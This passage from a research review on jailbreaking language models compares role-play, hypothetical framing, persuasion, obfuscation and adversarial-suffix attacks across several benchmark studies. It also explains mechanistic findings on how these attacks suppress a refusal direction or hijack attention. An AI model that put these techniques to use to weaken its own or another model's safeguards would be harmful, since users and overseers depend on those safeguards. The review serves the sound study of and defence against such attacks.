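On the original requests, the method either worked nearly every time or hardly ever. All five open-weight models failed badly, whereas four of the five closed models appeared almost immune at first. Size doesn't explain the split, because DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B are very large and still answered at least 94% of the requests in both tests. Release date doesn't explain it either, since Qwen3-235B came out after several of the models that resisted the method.

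The suffix attack's success rate on Qwen2.5-Max then rose from 0% to 74% on the new requests. The success rate of an unrelated method that rewrites the request also rose on this model, from 0% to 66%. Both increases suggest that something unusual affected the first test, perhaps a filter that recognised those requests or a technical fault, so the initial zeros are not good evidence that the model could resist a suffix. The near-zero results for o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet held up in the second test.

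As with Claude Sonnet 4, none of these figures separates the suffix's effect from the template's. To measure the suffix's effect, researchers would have to test each request alone, with the template, with the suffix and with both, allowing the same number of attempts each time. A suffix might add nothing to a strong template, or it might work only when a template is present.

### What a low success rate means

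A weak attack can easily make a model look robust. Luo and Han tested four suffix methods without templates on Llama 2 7B Chat, using the same requests, judge and number of tries for each. The success rates were 3%, 19%, 42% and 97%. Some of the suffixes had been made on Llama 2, which gave them an advantage, but a tester who tried only the weakest method would have concluded that the model was almost immune.

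The same problem affects results from open models, even though the tester can rule out hidden filters. Tan and colleagues got harmful answers to 4.0% of standard requests and 12.3% of coding requests from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. On standard requests, the rate was 39.9% for Llama 3.2 1B and 62.6% for Qwen2.5 0.5B. They had full access to the gradients, so either GPT-OSS-20B resisted or the search was too weak. They attribute the low rate to size, arguing that larger models are harder to optimise against. But the three models come from different companies and had different training, and the researchers kept the search short to save computing time. GPT-OSS-20B also reasons before it answers, so forcing an agreeable first few words may have less influence on its final answer.

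Xu and colleagues place LLM-Adaptive among methods that rely on exposed signals such as token probabilities. These let the attacker see whether a change to the suffix has made an agreeing answer slightly more likely, even while the model is still refusing. If a closed service hides the probabilities, the attacker has to make the suffix on another model and hope that it transfers. This could account for much of the gap between open and closed models in the table. Hiding the probabilities would protect the service, but it wouldn't show that the model could withstand a search by someone who had its weights.

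Hidden filters are another possible cause, and Meade and colleagues point out that a company may also have patched its model against known strings. Luo and Han add that a provider may apply stricter filters to accounts that repeatedly break its rules, so later prompts in an experiment could face stronger safeguards than earlier ones. Two of their five suffixes were already public, so the low rate for Claude Sonnet 4 could partly reflect protection against familiar strings. But the combined method also contained a published suffix and succeeded on 44% of requests, so no filter was blocking every prompt that ended in a strange string.

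There is some evidence that models themselves can resist suffixes. Meade and colleagues made suffixes directly on Llama 2 13B Chat, with full access and no filters, and raised the success rate by an average of only four percentage points. This result calls for caution, because Zou and colleagues reached 84% on the 7B version with the same basic search. The two teams used different requests and judges, and search results also vary greatly between runs. Preference training seems to make suffixes harder to find, but a few failed searches can't establish that none exist.

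There is little evidence on whether adversarial suffixes work against the newest closed models. Luo and Han report that all the kinds of jailbreak they studied had success rates near zero in pilot runs on state-of-the-art closed models, which was one reason they concentrated on older or smaller ones. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests, but did not include a suffix method. Fixed templates and encodings drew harmful answers in at most 0.17% of attempts on the two models they were tested on. When an attacking model could keep revising its prompt in response to the replies, the best method succeeded on 5.0% to 8.8% of requests, depending on the target. Like the templates and encodings, a suffix copied from an open model does not change after a refusal,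 so it would probably do badly against these models too.

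## Why does wording change whether a model refuses?

Role-play prompts and adversarial suffixes both seem to weaken an internal signal that leads a model to refuse, though in different ways. Explanations of why social pressure works are still mostly conjecture. Nearly all the evidence about models' internal workings comes from small and medium-sized open models, because the experiments require access to a model's weights and activations.

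### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Much later work starts from two explanations that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed in *Jailbroken* (2023). One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, a user might make a harmful request and tell the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. The phrase is harmless, so instruction training favours using it. A refusal is then an unlikely continuation, because refusals rarely follow enthusiastic phrases in pretraining text.

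The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may learn from web pages to read a simple code, while its safety training contains only requests in ordinary language. It can then understand an encoded request without having learned to refuse it.

Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 1.3 by changing one part of a prompt at a time. GPT-4 gave harmful answers when told to open with agreement, but stopped when the required opening was a neutral greeting. Another prompt, which banned the usual wording of refusals, failed on all 32 requests in their main set once the researchers reversed its rules to encourage apologies. Both altered prompts still told the model how to answer, so extra instructions alone were not enough to draw harmful answers. With encoded requests, encoding the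 question mattered more than encoding the answer, though encoding both worked best.

The two explanations cover different strategies. Wei and colleagues classify DAN as a case of competing objectives because the prompt is full of instructions about playing the character. They classify obfuscation as a case of mismatched generalisation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives another example of competing objectives, a harmful request disguised as an educational enquiry. Xu and colleagues similarly attribute the success of human-designed strategies to models' general tendency to help and follow instructions. Adversarial suffixes fit both explanations, because the search aims to make the model begin its reply agreeably and the resulting gibberish is unlike anything a safety team would normally write.

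That flexibility is also a weakness, because both explanations can fit the same result. A role-play prompt, for example, contains many instructions but may also be unlike the examples in safety training, so either explanation could account for its success. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends mismatched generalisation to prompts that combine techniques a model can withstand separately. Without the training data, outsiders can't check which prompts a model had learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues describe their own account of encoded requests as only likely.

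They also predicted that larger models would not solve the problem. The conflict between objectives comes from how a model is trained, not its size, and a more capable model can understand more kinds of disguised requests. Safety training would have to expand along with the model's abilities.

### The refusal direction

Researchers can look for a more specific cause in an open model. As the model processes a prompt, it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token and updates the list in every layer. Each list can be treated as a position in a space with many dimensions, and some directions in that space correspond to recognisable features of the text.

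Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction linked to refusal in 13 open chat models, which had between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, averaged the activations for each group and took the difference:

*r* = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

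They took these measurements at the formatting tokens that chat software adds between the user's request and the model's answer. Each layer and token position gives its own candidate for *r*, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best. This is the refusal direction. A projection shows how strongly a prompt activates it. If *x* is the activation and |*r*| is the length of *r*:

projection = (*x* · *r*) / |*r*|

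The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. Suppose activations had only two numbers and *r* were (3, 4), which has length 5. A harmful request with activation (5, 5) has a projection of 35/5, or 7. If rewording the request changes its activation to (1, 3), the projection falls to 3.

A fall like this could accompany compliance without causing it, so Arditi and colleagues changed the activations directly and kept the prompts the same. When they removed the component along *r* throughout a model, it stopped refusing many harmful requests. When they added *r*, models refused harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses could be dangerous. Removing the direction barely changed scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the intervention did not simply damage the models.

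However, something besides this direction must have helped Llama 2 refuse when its default system prompt was present. With the direction removed, the 7B chat model answered 79.9% of harmful requests without the system prompt but only 22.6% with it. For the 70B version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen models.

Later studies found that refusal involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews 2025 work in which Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them led to a similar trade-off between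 refusing more and refusing too much. Removing one direction left other components of refusal in place.

Researchers also use the name "refusal direction" for slightly different measurements. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares prompts that a model refused with prompts it answered, whereas Arditi and colleagues compare harmful requests with harmless ones. Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a direction found by the second method could represent harm, refusal or a mixture. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what their directions mean.

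### Recognising harm and refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying cases where a model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last token of the user's request, the activations for harmful requests that the model answered resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last formatting token before the answer, the activations for these same requests resembled those for harmless requests that the model had answered. The earlier position therefore seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the later one whether the model is about to refuse.

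Zhao and colleagues noticed that a model may stop refusing a request when the formatting tokens are missing. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means the two are at right angles.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals don't show how the two differ. Zhao and colleagues instead described a harmless request to the model and asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

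The result is good causal evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than trigger refusals, because here it produced a word of agreement. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not change the model's assessment, because that direction promotes refusing words such as "No". In the researchers' example of a request about a bomb, adding the refusal direction also produced "No", which was the wrong answer.

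The refusal signal was low overall across the jailbreak prompts tested, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some types of prompt. So a model can comply even though its activations still mark the request as harmful.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals for three kinds of jailbreak in Llama 3.1 8B and found similar patterns in Qwen2.5 7B.

| Successful jailbreak | Harmfulness signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer |
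|---|---|---|
| DAN persona | High | Suppressed |
| Request rewritten by another model | Suppressed | Active |
| Request disguised as computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The persona result matches Zhao's, but the result for rewritten requests is puzzling, because those prompts should have failed if an active refusal signal were enough to cause a refusal. The result also contradicts Chua and colleagues' statement that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. The signal may have been too weak, or it may lead to refusal only when the model also represents the request as harmful.

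They then trained the models so that both signals would rise together on harmful requests, and the average attack success rate fell by more than three-quarters. This is consistent with the idea that models can recognise harm without refusing. However, the training also included explicit examples of refusals, so linking the signals may not account for all of the improvement.

The harmfulness signal can also return after the answer has started, yet the model continues writing. Chua and colleagues found the signal in the first 32 tokens of answers to persona and rewritten prompts, and more weakly in answers to prompts disguised as code. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that it becomes clearer as a harmful response grows longer, although it is easiest to detect when researchers insert the formatting tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn.

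### Why the first few words matter

A model may fail to stop because its safety training mostly taught it how to begin. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. When they gave the Llama 2 7B chat model 330 harmful requests, 96.1% of its responses opened with one of two stock phrases. They then compared chat models with the pretrained versions from which developers had made them, while both processed the same harmful answers. At each token position, they measured:

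difference = Σᵥ *p*(*v*) log [*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)]

Here *p*(*v*) is the probability that the chat model gives to *v* as the next token, and *q*(*v*) is the pretrained model's probability. The sum runs over the vocabulary, and the result is 0 if the two models' probabilities are identical. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the difference was much larger over the first few tokens of the answer than later.

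Simple probability shows how this can make a model look safe. The chance of a particular harmful answer is the chance of its first token multiplied by the chance of the rest once that token is in place:

*p*(answer) = *p*(first token) × *p*(rest, given the first token)

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by reducing only the probability of its first token. Suppose that probability is 0.001, and the rest of the answer would follow with a probability of 0.9. Raising the first probability to 0.5 makes the whole answer 500 times as likely, even if the second stays at 0.9. Adversarial suffixes are designed to raise the probability of the opening, since the usual search scores each suffix only by how likely it makes that opening.

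Qi and colleagues tested the idea by supplying the first words of the model's answer. The pretrained Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests on its own, but to as few as 2.1% when its answer began with a stock refusal. The chat model rarely gave harmful answers on its own, but did so 42.1% of the time when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer.

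Ordinary training gives a model little reason to refuse once it has started a harmful answer. People seldom write examples in which an answer starts to help with a crime and then changes to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets no practice at recovering from one. Qi and colleagues provided that practice with 256 artificial examples, many of which began with part of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal.

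| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Before the extra training | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial suffix, second set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, first set of requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The extra training nearly eliminated the weakness to supplied openings, but suffixes kept about 30% to 50% of their previous success. Shallow training therefore explains a good part of the suffixes' effect but probably not all of it. Attacks that vary the sampling settings also became much less successful. This fits the same explanation, because if only the opening blocks a harmful answer, a user who samples enough times will eventually get a different opening.

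Safety training can also affect more or less of a response, depending on the method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged training schedule suppressed unsafe tokens more strongly than standard training throughout the response. For tokens 20 to 100, the increase in suppression was 2.7-fold, averaged over three models.

This account explains less about role-play and framing. It can explain why a prompt works when it dictates how a character must begin its reply, but not why merely describing a character would make refusals less likely. It may also need revision for models that reason before they answer, because their first tokens are part of the reasoning. Such a model could agree at the start of its reasoning and still refuse in the final answer.

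### How suffixes draw attention away from the request

Chat models pass information between tokens through attention, which lets each token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. A suffix therefore can't change the activations of the request it follows, only what the formatting tokens and the answer take from that request. A role-play prompt usually comes before the request, so it can alter how the model processes the request itself.

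Arditi and colleagues found early evidence that an adversarial suffix can suppress a model's refusal signal, though they tested only one suffix on a 1.8B Qwen model. The signal stayed high when they added a random string to a harmful request, but fell to about the level of a harmless request when they added the adversarial suffix, which was the same length. In the parts of the network that contributed most to the signal, the adversarial suffix shifted attention from the request to itself.

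In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied the effect on a much larger scale. They made 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest on 20% to 60%.

To find out how the suffixes worked, researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked the flow of information from the suffix to the formatting tokens just before the answer. The attacks then almost always failed, and they usually failed even when the researchers supplied an agreeable opening for the answer. The suffix must therefore do more than produce the right first words, which may be why deeper safety training reduced its effect without removing it.

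They also ran the reverse experiment on 300 pairs, each made up of a failed and a successful attack on the same request. They copied the attention output at the formatting tokens from the successful attack into the failed one, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Together, the two tests show that this flow of information was necessary for the attacks to succeed and, in most cases, sufficient.

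Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much of the attention output came from the suffix. If *Y* is the total attention output at the last token before the answer, and *Y*ₛ is the part that comes from the suffix, then:

suffix's share = (*Y*ₛ · *Y*) / (*Y* · *Y*)

Adversarial suffixes had a share more than 1.5 times as large as that of other added text, including random strings, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak that demanded cooperation. Because the shares of all the earlier tokens add up to 1, the share of the harmful request fell.

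Suffixes with larger shares also worked on more requests, with a correlation of 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest. The pattern held even among attempts the model had refused, so it was not merely a by-product of success. Weakening the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the formatting tokens cut the success rate from 60% to between 9% and 24% in three small models, with little loss of general ability.

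This is the most complete causal evidence for any of the three strategies, but it covers only one search method and models of up to 8 billion parameters. It also suggests that the mechanism is partly specific to suffixes, since the handwritten jailbreak dominated attention less than the suffixes did.

### What predicts transfer

If suffixes work by reducing the refusal signal, those that reduce it most should transfer best to other requests. Ball and colleagues tested this prediction in a 2025 study of Qwen2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3.2 1B. For each model, they made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests and tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations of suffix and new request per model.

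For every combination, they measured how strongly the request activated the refusal direction by itself, and how far the suffix reduced this activation:

suffix push = (refusal signal for the request alone) − (refusal signal with the suffix)

They also measured how far the suffix moved the activations in other directions. The table shows how well each quantity predicted success when they considered all three together. A coefficient of *b* means that increasing the quantity by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by *e*ᵇ, so a coefficient of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7 and 3 by about 20.

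| Model | Request's refusal signal | Suffix push | Movement in other directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 |
| Vicuna 13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.18 (not significant) | 1.06 | 0.53 |

Suffix push was the strongest predictor in every model except Vicuna, where the request's own refusal signal mattered more. Movement in other directions helped in two models and hurt in the other two. These measurements accounted for 50% to 69% of the variation in success in three of the models, but only 19% in Llama 3.2. Similarity in meaning accounted for at most 5%.

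The same quantities predicted suffix transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen. So few suffixes transferred from Qwen to Llama 3.2 that the researchers found no significant predictor.

Suffix push is a strong predictor of success partly because the researchers measured it at the end of the prompt, when whether the model will refuse may already be largely determined. A large push could therefore be an early sign of compliance as much as a cause of it. The researchers' interventions had modest effects. When they reworded requests to change the refusal signal, the correlation with success was only −0.08 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama 3.2. When they altered the suffix search to favour a larger push, the success rate on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting and fell below 1.4% at the most extreme ones.

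### Personas and the default assistant

In role-play, unlike in a suffix attack, the user asks the model to answer as a different character. After pretraining, a model can continue text in the voice of almost any character. Later training makes the default character a helpful assistant that declines harmful requests. According to the persona account, a role-play prompt weakens refusal by moving the model away from that default.

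Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) identified directions in a model's activations for traits such as evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to make things up. According to its summary, researchers can use these directions to monitor, predict and control changes in the assistant's character. A nasty persona could make an answer more toxic by shifting the assistant's character, even if it had no effect on refusals.

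In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded activations for a wide range of character types in several open-weight models and found the direction along which the characters differed most. That direction measured how close a model was to its default assistant. Anthropic describes the assistant's end of it as close to helpful, professional human types.

*The Assistant Axis* reports that steering a model towards the assistant end of the axis reinforced helpful and harmless behaviour, while steering it away made the model more likely to identify as something else. Movement along the axis also predicts persona drift, in which a model slips into harmful or bizarre behaviour that is out of character for the assistant. The steering results are causal, but the link with drift is predictive and based on measurement.

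The persona account explains some of the role-play results better than the competing-objectives account does. In experiments by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, playing a character made models' refusals less reliable even without any instruction to ignore rules, and the effect weakened as the models drifted out of character. The persona account could also explain why a rude character and a rule-free one have different effects. A character could be much ruder than the assistant and still decline dangerous requests, or be polite and decline nothing.

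However, a simple version of this account does not fit the Chinese models, DeepSeek and Hunyuan. Hostile descriptions made them refuse more often, even though a hostile person is presumably further from the default assistant than a normal one. Either these models had learned to treat hostile roles as a warning sign, or distance from the assistant is only one of several influences on refusal.

Role-play may also interfere with the measurements. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 conference paper, found that the direction for a given trait, such as assertiveness, changes with the character the model is playing. A direction found without role-play may therefore be a poor guide during it. The same could be true of the refusal direction. If so, a low reading under a DAN prompt could mean that the model is less likely to refuse, that it is representing refusal differently,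 or both.

### Human patterns of persuasion

Meincke and colleagues suggest that models respond to persuasion because they learned from human writing. People in that writing often defer to experts, return favours and stick to what they have already agreed to. A model that has learned these patterns could reproduce them when a user mentions an expert or begins with a small request, without having anything like a human motive.

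If the idea is right, techniques that persuade people should also persuade models. The evidence is mixed. Cialdini's principles worked on drug requests, but door-in-the-face backfired with some of the models Jordan tested. Opening with an easy question also backfired, even though a human desire for consistency should have made it effective. The models may have learned some social patterns and not others.

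These experiments measured only behaviour, mostly in closed models, so they can't show where the tendency comes from. Human feedback is another possible source. If raters prefer agreeable answers, training on their preferences could teach a model to give way under social pressure even if pretraining had not. Researchers could distinguish the two by giving one model the same persuasive prompts before and after its feedback training. For a stronger test, they could train small models on text with fewer examples of deference and see whether appeals to authority lose their effect.

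Zhao and colleagues found some indirect evidence using a classifier based on the model's internal harmfulness signal. Of the persuasive prompts that had succeeded against Qwen2, it identified 75% as harmful, while Llama Guard, which uses only the text, identified 17.8%. Persuasion had evidently made the requests look harmless to an outside filter without removing most of the internal signal. This resembles the result for personas more than the one for rewritten requests, but it doesn't show why the model complied.

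### Does one mechanism cover all three strategies?

A weaker refusal signal is the best candidate for a mechanism that the prompting strategies share. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) found that model activations were less similar to the refusal direction across adversarial prompts, and concluded that jailbreaks directly alter a model's safety-related activations. But every prompt alters activations, and this correlation would appear whether the weaker signal caused the model to comply or only accompanied its compliance. Intervention experiments provide firmer evidence, though they have tested some strategies more than others.

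| Strategy | Leading explanation | Evidence from changing activations | Models behind that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Moves the model away from its default assistant, and lowers the refusal signal | Steering changes how strongly the model keeps to the assistant character | Several open-weight models |
| Framing: stated purpose or rewriting | Sets helpfulness against refusal, or makes the request register as less harmful | Steering changes whether the model labels a request harmful | Llama and Qwen chat models |
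| Framing: social pressure | Activates human patterns of deference and consistency | None for the social patterns themselves | None |
| Adversarial suffix | Draws attention from the request and makes an agreeable opening likely | Blocking the suffix's influence stops the attack, and copying it restores the attack | Mainly Gemma 2 2B |

The evidence suggests that wording affects refusal in several ways, often by weakening the model's refusal signal. Rewritten requests are the main exception, because they lowered the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal active. For some of these requests, the lower harmfulness signal may be correct, since rewriting can turn a request for instructions into a milder request for an explanation.

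Xu and colleagues point out that two attacks with similar success rates may exploit different weaknesses and need different defences. Limiting a suffix's influence on attention might do nothing to stop an attack that uses a persona, and training a model to recover from a bad opening might not help if the model never detects that the request is harmful.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to the chatbots people use. Wei and colleagues tested commercial models in 2023, but without access to their internals. The experiments on activations used open models with up to 72 billion parameters. Most were from 2024 or earlier, and they answered without a separate reasoning stage. A company could run the same experiments on its current models, since it has the weights.

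Comparisons across strategies are also incomplete. Chua and colleagues left out suffixes because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed them, but that analysis covered one suffix on one small model. A better experiment would apply a role, a framing and a suffix to the same requests in the same model, each with a matched control, and record both signals. Researchers could then restore the refusal signal to its original level and see whether the refusals return. They would also need to test harmless prompts this way, because adding enough of the refusal direction makes a model refuse almost anything, including a question about yoga. If restoring the signal brought back refusals only for harmful requests, under all three strategies, it would be strong evidence of a shared mechanism.

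## Which strategy has the largest effect when they are tested side by side?

Four recent studies each tested several strategies on the same models, and no strategy had the largest effect in all of them. The two clearest results are that hypothetical framing worked far better than plain role-play in the only study that tested both, and that adversarial suffixes worked well mainly when the attacker could search for them on the target model itself.

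### Five strategies on seven open models

In November 2026, Niloy and Rahaman made the simplest comparison. They wrote 50 prompts for each of five strategies and ran every prompt once on each of seven open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Phi-4, a Microsoft model and one of the seven tested, judged the responses. The table counts a response as a success if Phi-4 labelled it harmful or partly harmful.

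| Strategy | All seven models | Lowest and highest model | Without Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 7.7% | 0% to 46% | 1.3% |
| Instruction override | 8.0% | 0% to 36% | 3.3% |
| Role-play | 14.0% | 2% to 62% | 6.0% |
| Hypothetical framing | 53.4% | 18% to 94% | 46.7% |
| Obfuscation | 62.3% | 56% to 72% | 60.7% |

Mistral 7B answered nearly half of the direct requests and accounted for 31 of the 49 role-play successes. On the other six models, role-play raised the success rate by less than five percentage points over the direct request. Overrides had even less effect, and on Mistral they succeeded less often than the direct request.

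The large gap between hypothetical framing and role-play is harder to dismiss because it appears in all seven models. Differences in the underlying requests may still explain part of it. The paper describes a separate set of 50 prompts for each strategy and does not say that the sets share the same requests, so the hypothetical prompts could have contained milder ones.

The definition of success matters more than any of this. The overall success rate was 29.1% when partial harm was counted, but only 2.6% (45 of 1,750 responses) when success required Phi-4 to label a response fully harmful. Obfuscation produced 25 of those 45, a rate of 7.1%. It still ranks first, since hypothetical framing would reach only 5.7% even if it had produced the other 20, but this lead is fragile because it rests on so few responses.

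A second judge, which looked for refusal phrases and treated very short responses as refusals, gave a similar overall success rate of 27.0% but different results for individual models. It put Llama 3 8B at 16.8% and Llama 3.1 8B at 40.8%, while Phi-4 put them at 17.2% and 18.4%. Most of the apparent gap between the two models arose because the second judge recognised refusals written with straight apostrophes but not curly ones, so it counted at least 49 of Llama 3.1's refusals as successes. Counting those as refusals lowers Llama 3.1's rate to about 21%.

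Neither judge has been checked properly against human labels. Niloy and Rahaman report that a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm, and they call their headline result provisional. Phi-4 also received only the first 500 characters of each response. That could matter especially for fiction, because a story may take a paragraph or two to reach any harmful content.

### The same attacks under three judges

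In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared judges as well as attacks. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using the same 50 requests from AdvBench, a collection that Zou and colleagues published with their suffix attack. Three judges assessed the results: a refusal-phrase rule, a classifier trained on human preferences between answers, and Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT instructions.

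| Strategy | Refusal-phrase rule | Trained classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Adversarial suffix | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |

Nested fiction here means a science-fiction story with several characters and layers, so it combines a hypothetical setting with role-play. Fiction, persuasion and the suffix were nearly equally successful under the refusal-phrase rule. The suffix was well ahead under the classifier, and fiction had no successes. Persuasion ranked first and the suffix last of the three under the model judge.

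The classifier was harsher than the model judge on fiction and far more generous on translation, so the two differ in more than overall strictness. On translation, the model judge was probably closer to the truth. When the researchers read Vicuna's 50 final responses, they found that 31 had translated the request back into English instead of answering it, which is neither a refusal nor any help. The other strategies have no human labels to show which judge was more accurate, and Qwen3-30B was judging the results of persuasive prompts it had written itself.

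Persuasion ranked first under the model judge largely because Vicuna fulfilled all 50 requests under persuasion. On Llama 2, fiction scored 30%, persuasion 22% and the suffix 18%. On Qwen3, the figures were 50%, 36% and 28%. Fiction beat persuasion on both models, even though each request was tried with five persuasion techniques and only once with fiction.

The translation result also makes Niloy and Rahaman's obfuscation figure look less reliable. Their obfuscated prompts included foreign languages, ciphers and altered spelling, which a small model can easily misread. Their judge had a separate label for confused responses, but nobody has shown that it applied the label correctly.

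### Thirteen methods in Security Cube

The Security Cube benchmark by Xu and colleagues has the most results of the four comparisons, covering 13 methods, ten models and 200 HarmBench requests. GPT-4o judged the responses, Llama Guard judged them again, and people settled the cases where the two disagreed. This procedure is more careful than the one used in either of the studies above.

Xu and colleagues sort the methods by how an attacker produces the prompt. The table regroups them by what the prompt does, which is closer to this report's categories, and averages the results within each group.

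| Group | Methods | Average success | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn conversation | ActorBreaker | 61% | 25% to 80% |
| Harmless-looking task with the request disguised | ReNeLLM, CodeAttacker | 60% | 28% to 82% |
| Written template with a suffix | LLM-Adaptive | 58% | 0% to 99% |
| Altered copies of human-written jailbreaks | GPTFuzzer | 52% | 1% to 93% |
| Persuasion | PAP | 49% | 10% to 75% |
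| Rewriting by an attacking model | PAIR, AutoDAN-Turbo | 45% | 16% to 76% |
| Obfuscation | Flip, Multijail, CipherChat, DrAttack, Best-of-N | 29% | 2% to 46% |

Obfuscation had the highest rate in the seven-model study but ranks last here. The averages for individual obfuscation methods range from 18% for Best-of-N to 42% for Flip, which scrambles the order of the text.

Persuasion is the only one of the three main strategies that appears in a fairly pure form. The 13 methods include no plain role-play prompt and no suffix without a template. Many of the other methods mix strategies, so a high score for one of them can't be credited to a single strategy. ReNeLLM combines framing with disguise by rewriting the request and then hiding it inside an ordinary-looking task, and CodeAttacker does something similar with computer code. GPTFuzzer starts from jailbreaks that people have shared, which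 often combine a role, a story and an override. PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo let another model write whatever seems to work.

The results also lack a row for the direct request. HarmBench requests are serious enough that most models would probably refuse them if asked directly, but without that baseline readers can't tell how many percentage points any method added.

Averages conceal a difference in how widely each method works. Xu and colleagues measure this with a concentration index. If αᵢ is a method's success rate on model *i*:

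concentration = Σᵢ (αᵢ / Σⱼ αⱼ)²

The index ranges from 0.1, when a method works equally well on all ten models, to 1, when it works on only one. ActorBreaker and CodeAttacker scored 0.11, close to the minimum. LLM-Adaptive scored 0.16 because it worked about equally well on six models and failed almost completely on the other four.

The ranking changed when Xu and colleagues reran the test with new requests on nine of the models. AutoDAN-Turbo's average on those nine rose from 43% to 69%, while CodeAttacker's fell from 57% to 31% and GPTFuzzer's from 51% to 29%. Persuasion's average barely changed, from 50% to 49%.

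Some of this change may come from unstable measurements rather than the requests. The paper gives two different rates for several combinations of method, model and request set that should each have one. For Best-of-N on Qwen2.5 7B with the new requests, the rate is 6% in one table and 52% in another. For PAIR on Mistral with the original requests, it is 79.5% in one place and 96% in another. Differences of ten or twenty points between methods on a single model therefore mean little, and even the averages deserve some caution.

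### Role-play, overrides and suffixes on the same questions

In *JailbreakRadar* (ACL 2025), Chu, Liu and colleagues come closest to a three-way comparison, covering 17 methods and nine models. They put 160 questions to each model, ten in each of 16 categories. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses, and its verdicts matched human labels on about 95% of a sample of 640, compared with 76% when responses were judged by matching refusal phrases. Unlike the judges used by Nguyen and colleagues and by Niloy and Rahaman, this one was checked on the kind of response it had to judge.

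The methods include a role-play prompt called AIM, two overrides that claim a developer mode is active, and a plain suffix found using Zou and colleagues' search method. The search needs a model's weights, so the researchers ran it only on the five open models: Vicuna, Zhipu's ChatGLM3 and three generations of Llama. On those five, the suffix averaged 57%, role-play 41%, the direct request 40% and the two overrides 36%.

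Role-play and overrides showed no benefit over direct requests, but that baseline is misleadingly high because the models readily answered many of the questions without a jailbreak. The questions appear to be the same 160 that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised for including harmless ones. In six of the 16 categories, including political activities and impersonation, direct requests succeeded at least 78% of the time. A jailbreak can add little in those categories and can lower the success rate. Llama 3.1 answered nine out of ten political questions when asked directly but none inside the role-play prompt, which it seems to have rejected regardless of the question.

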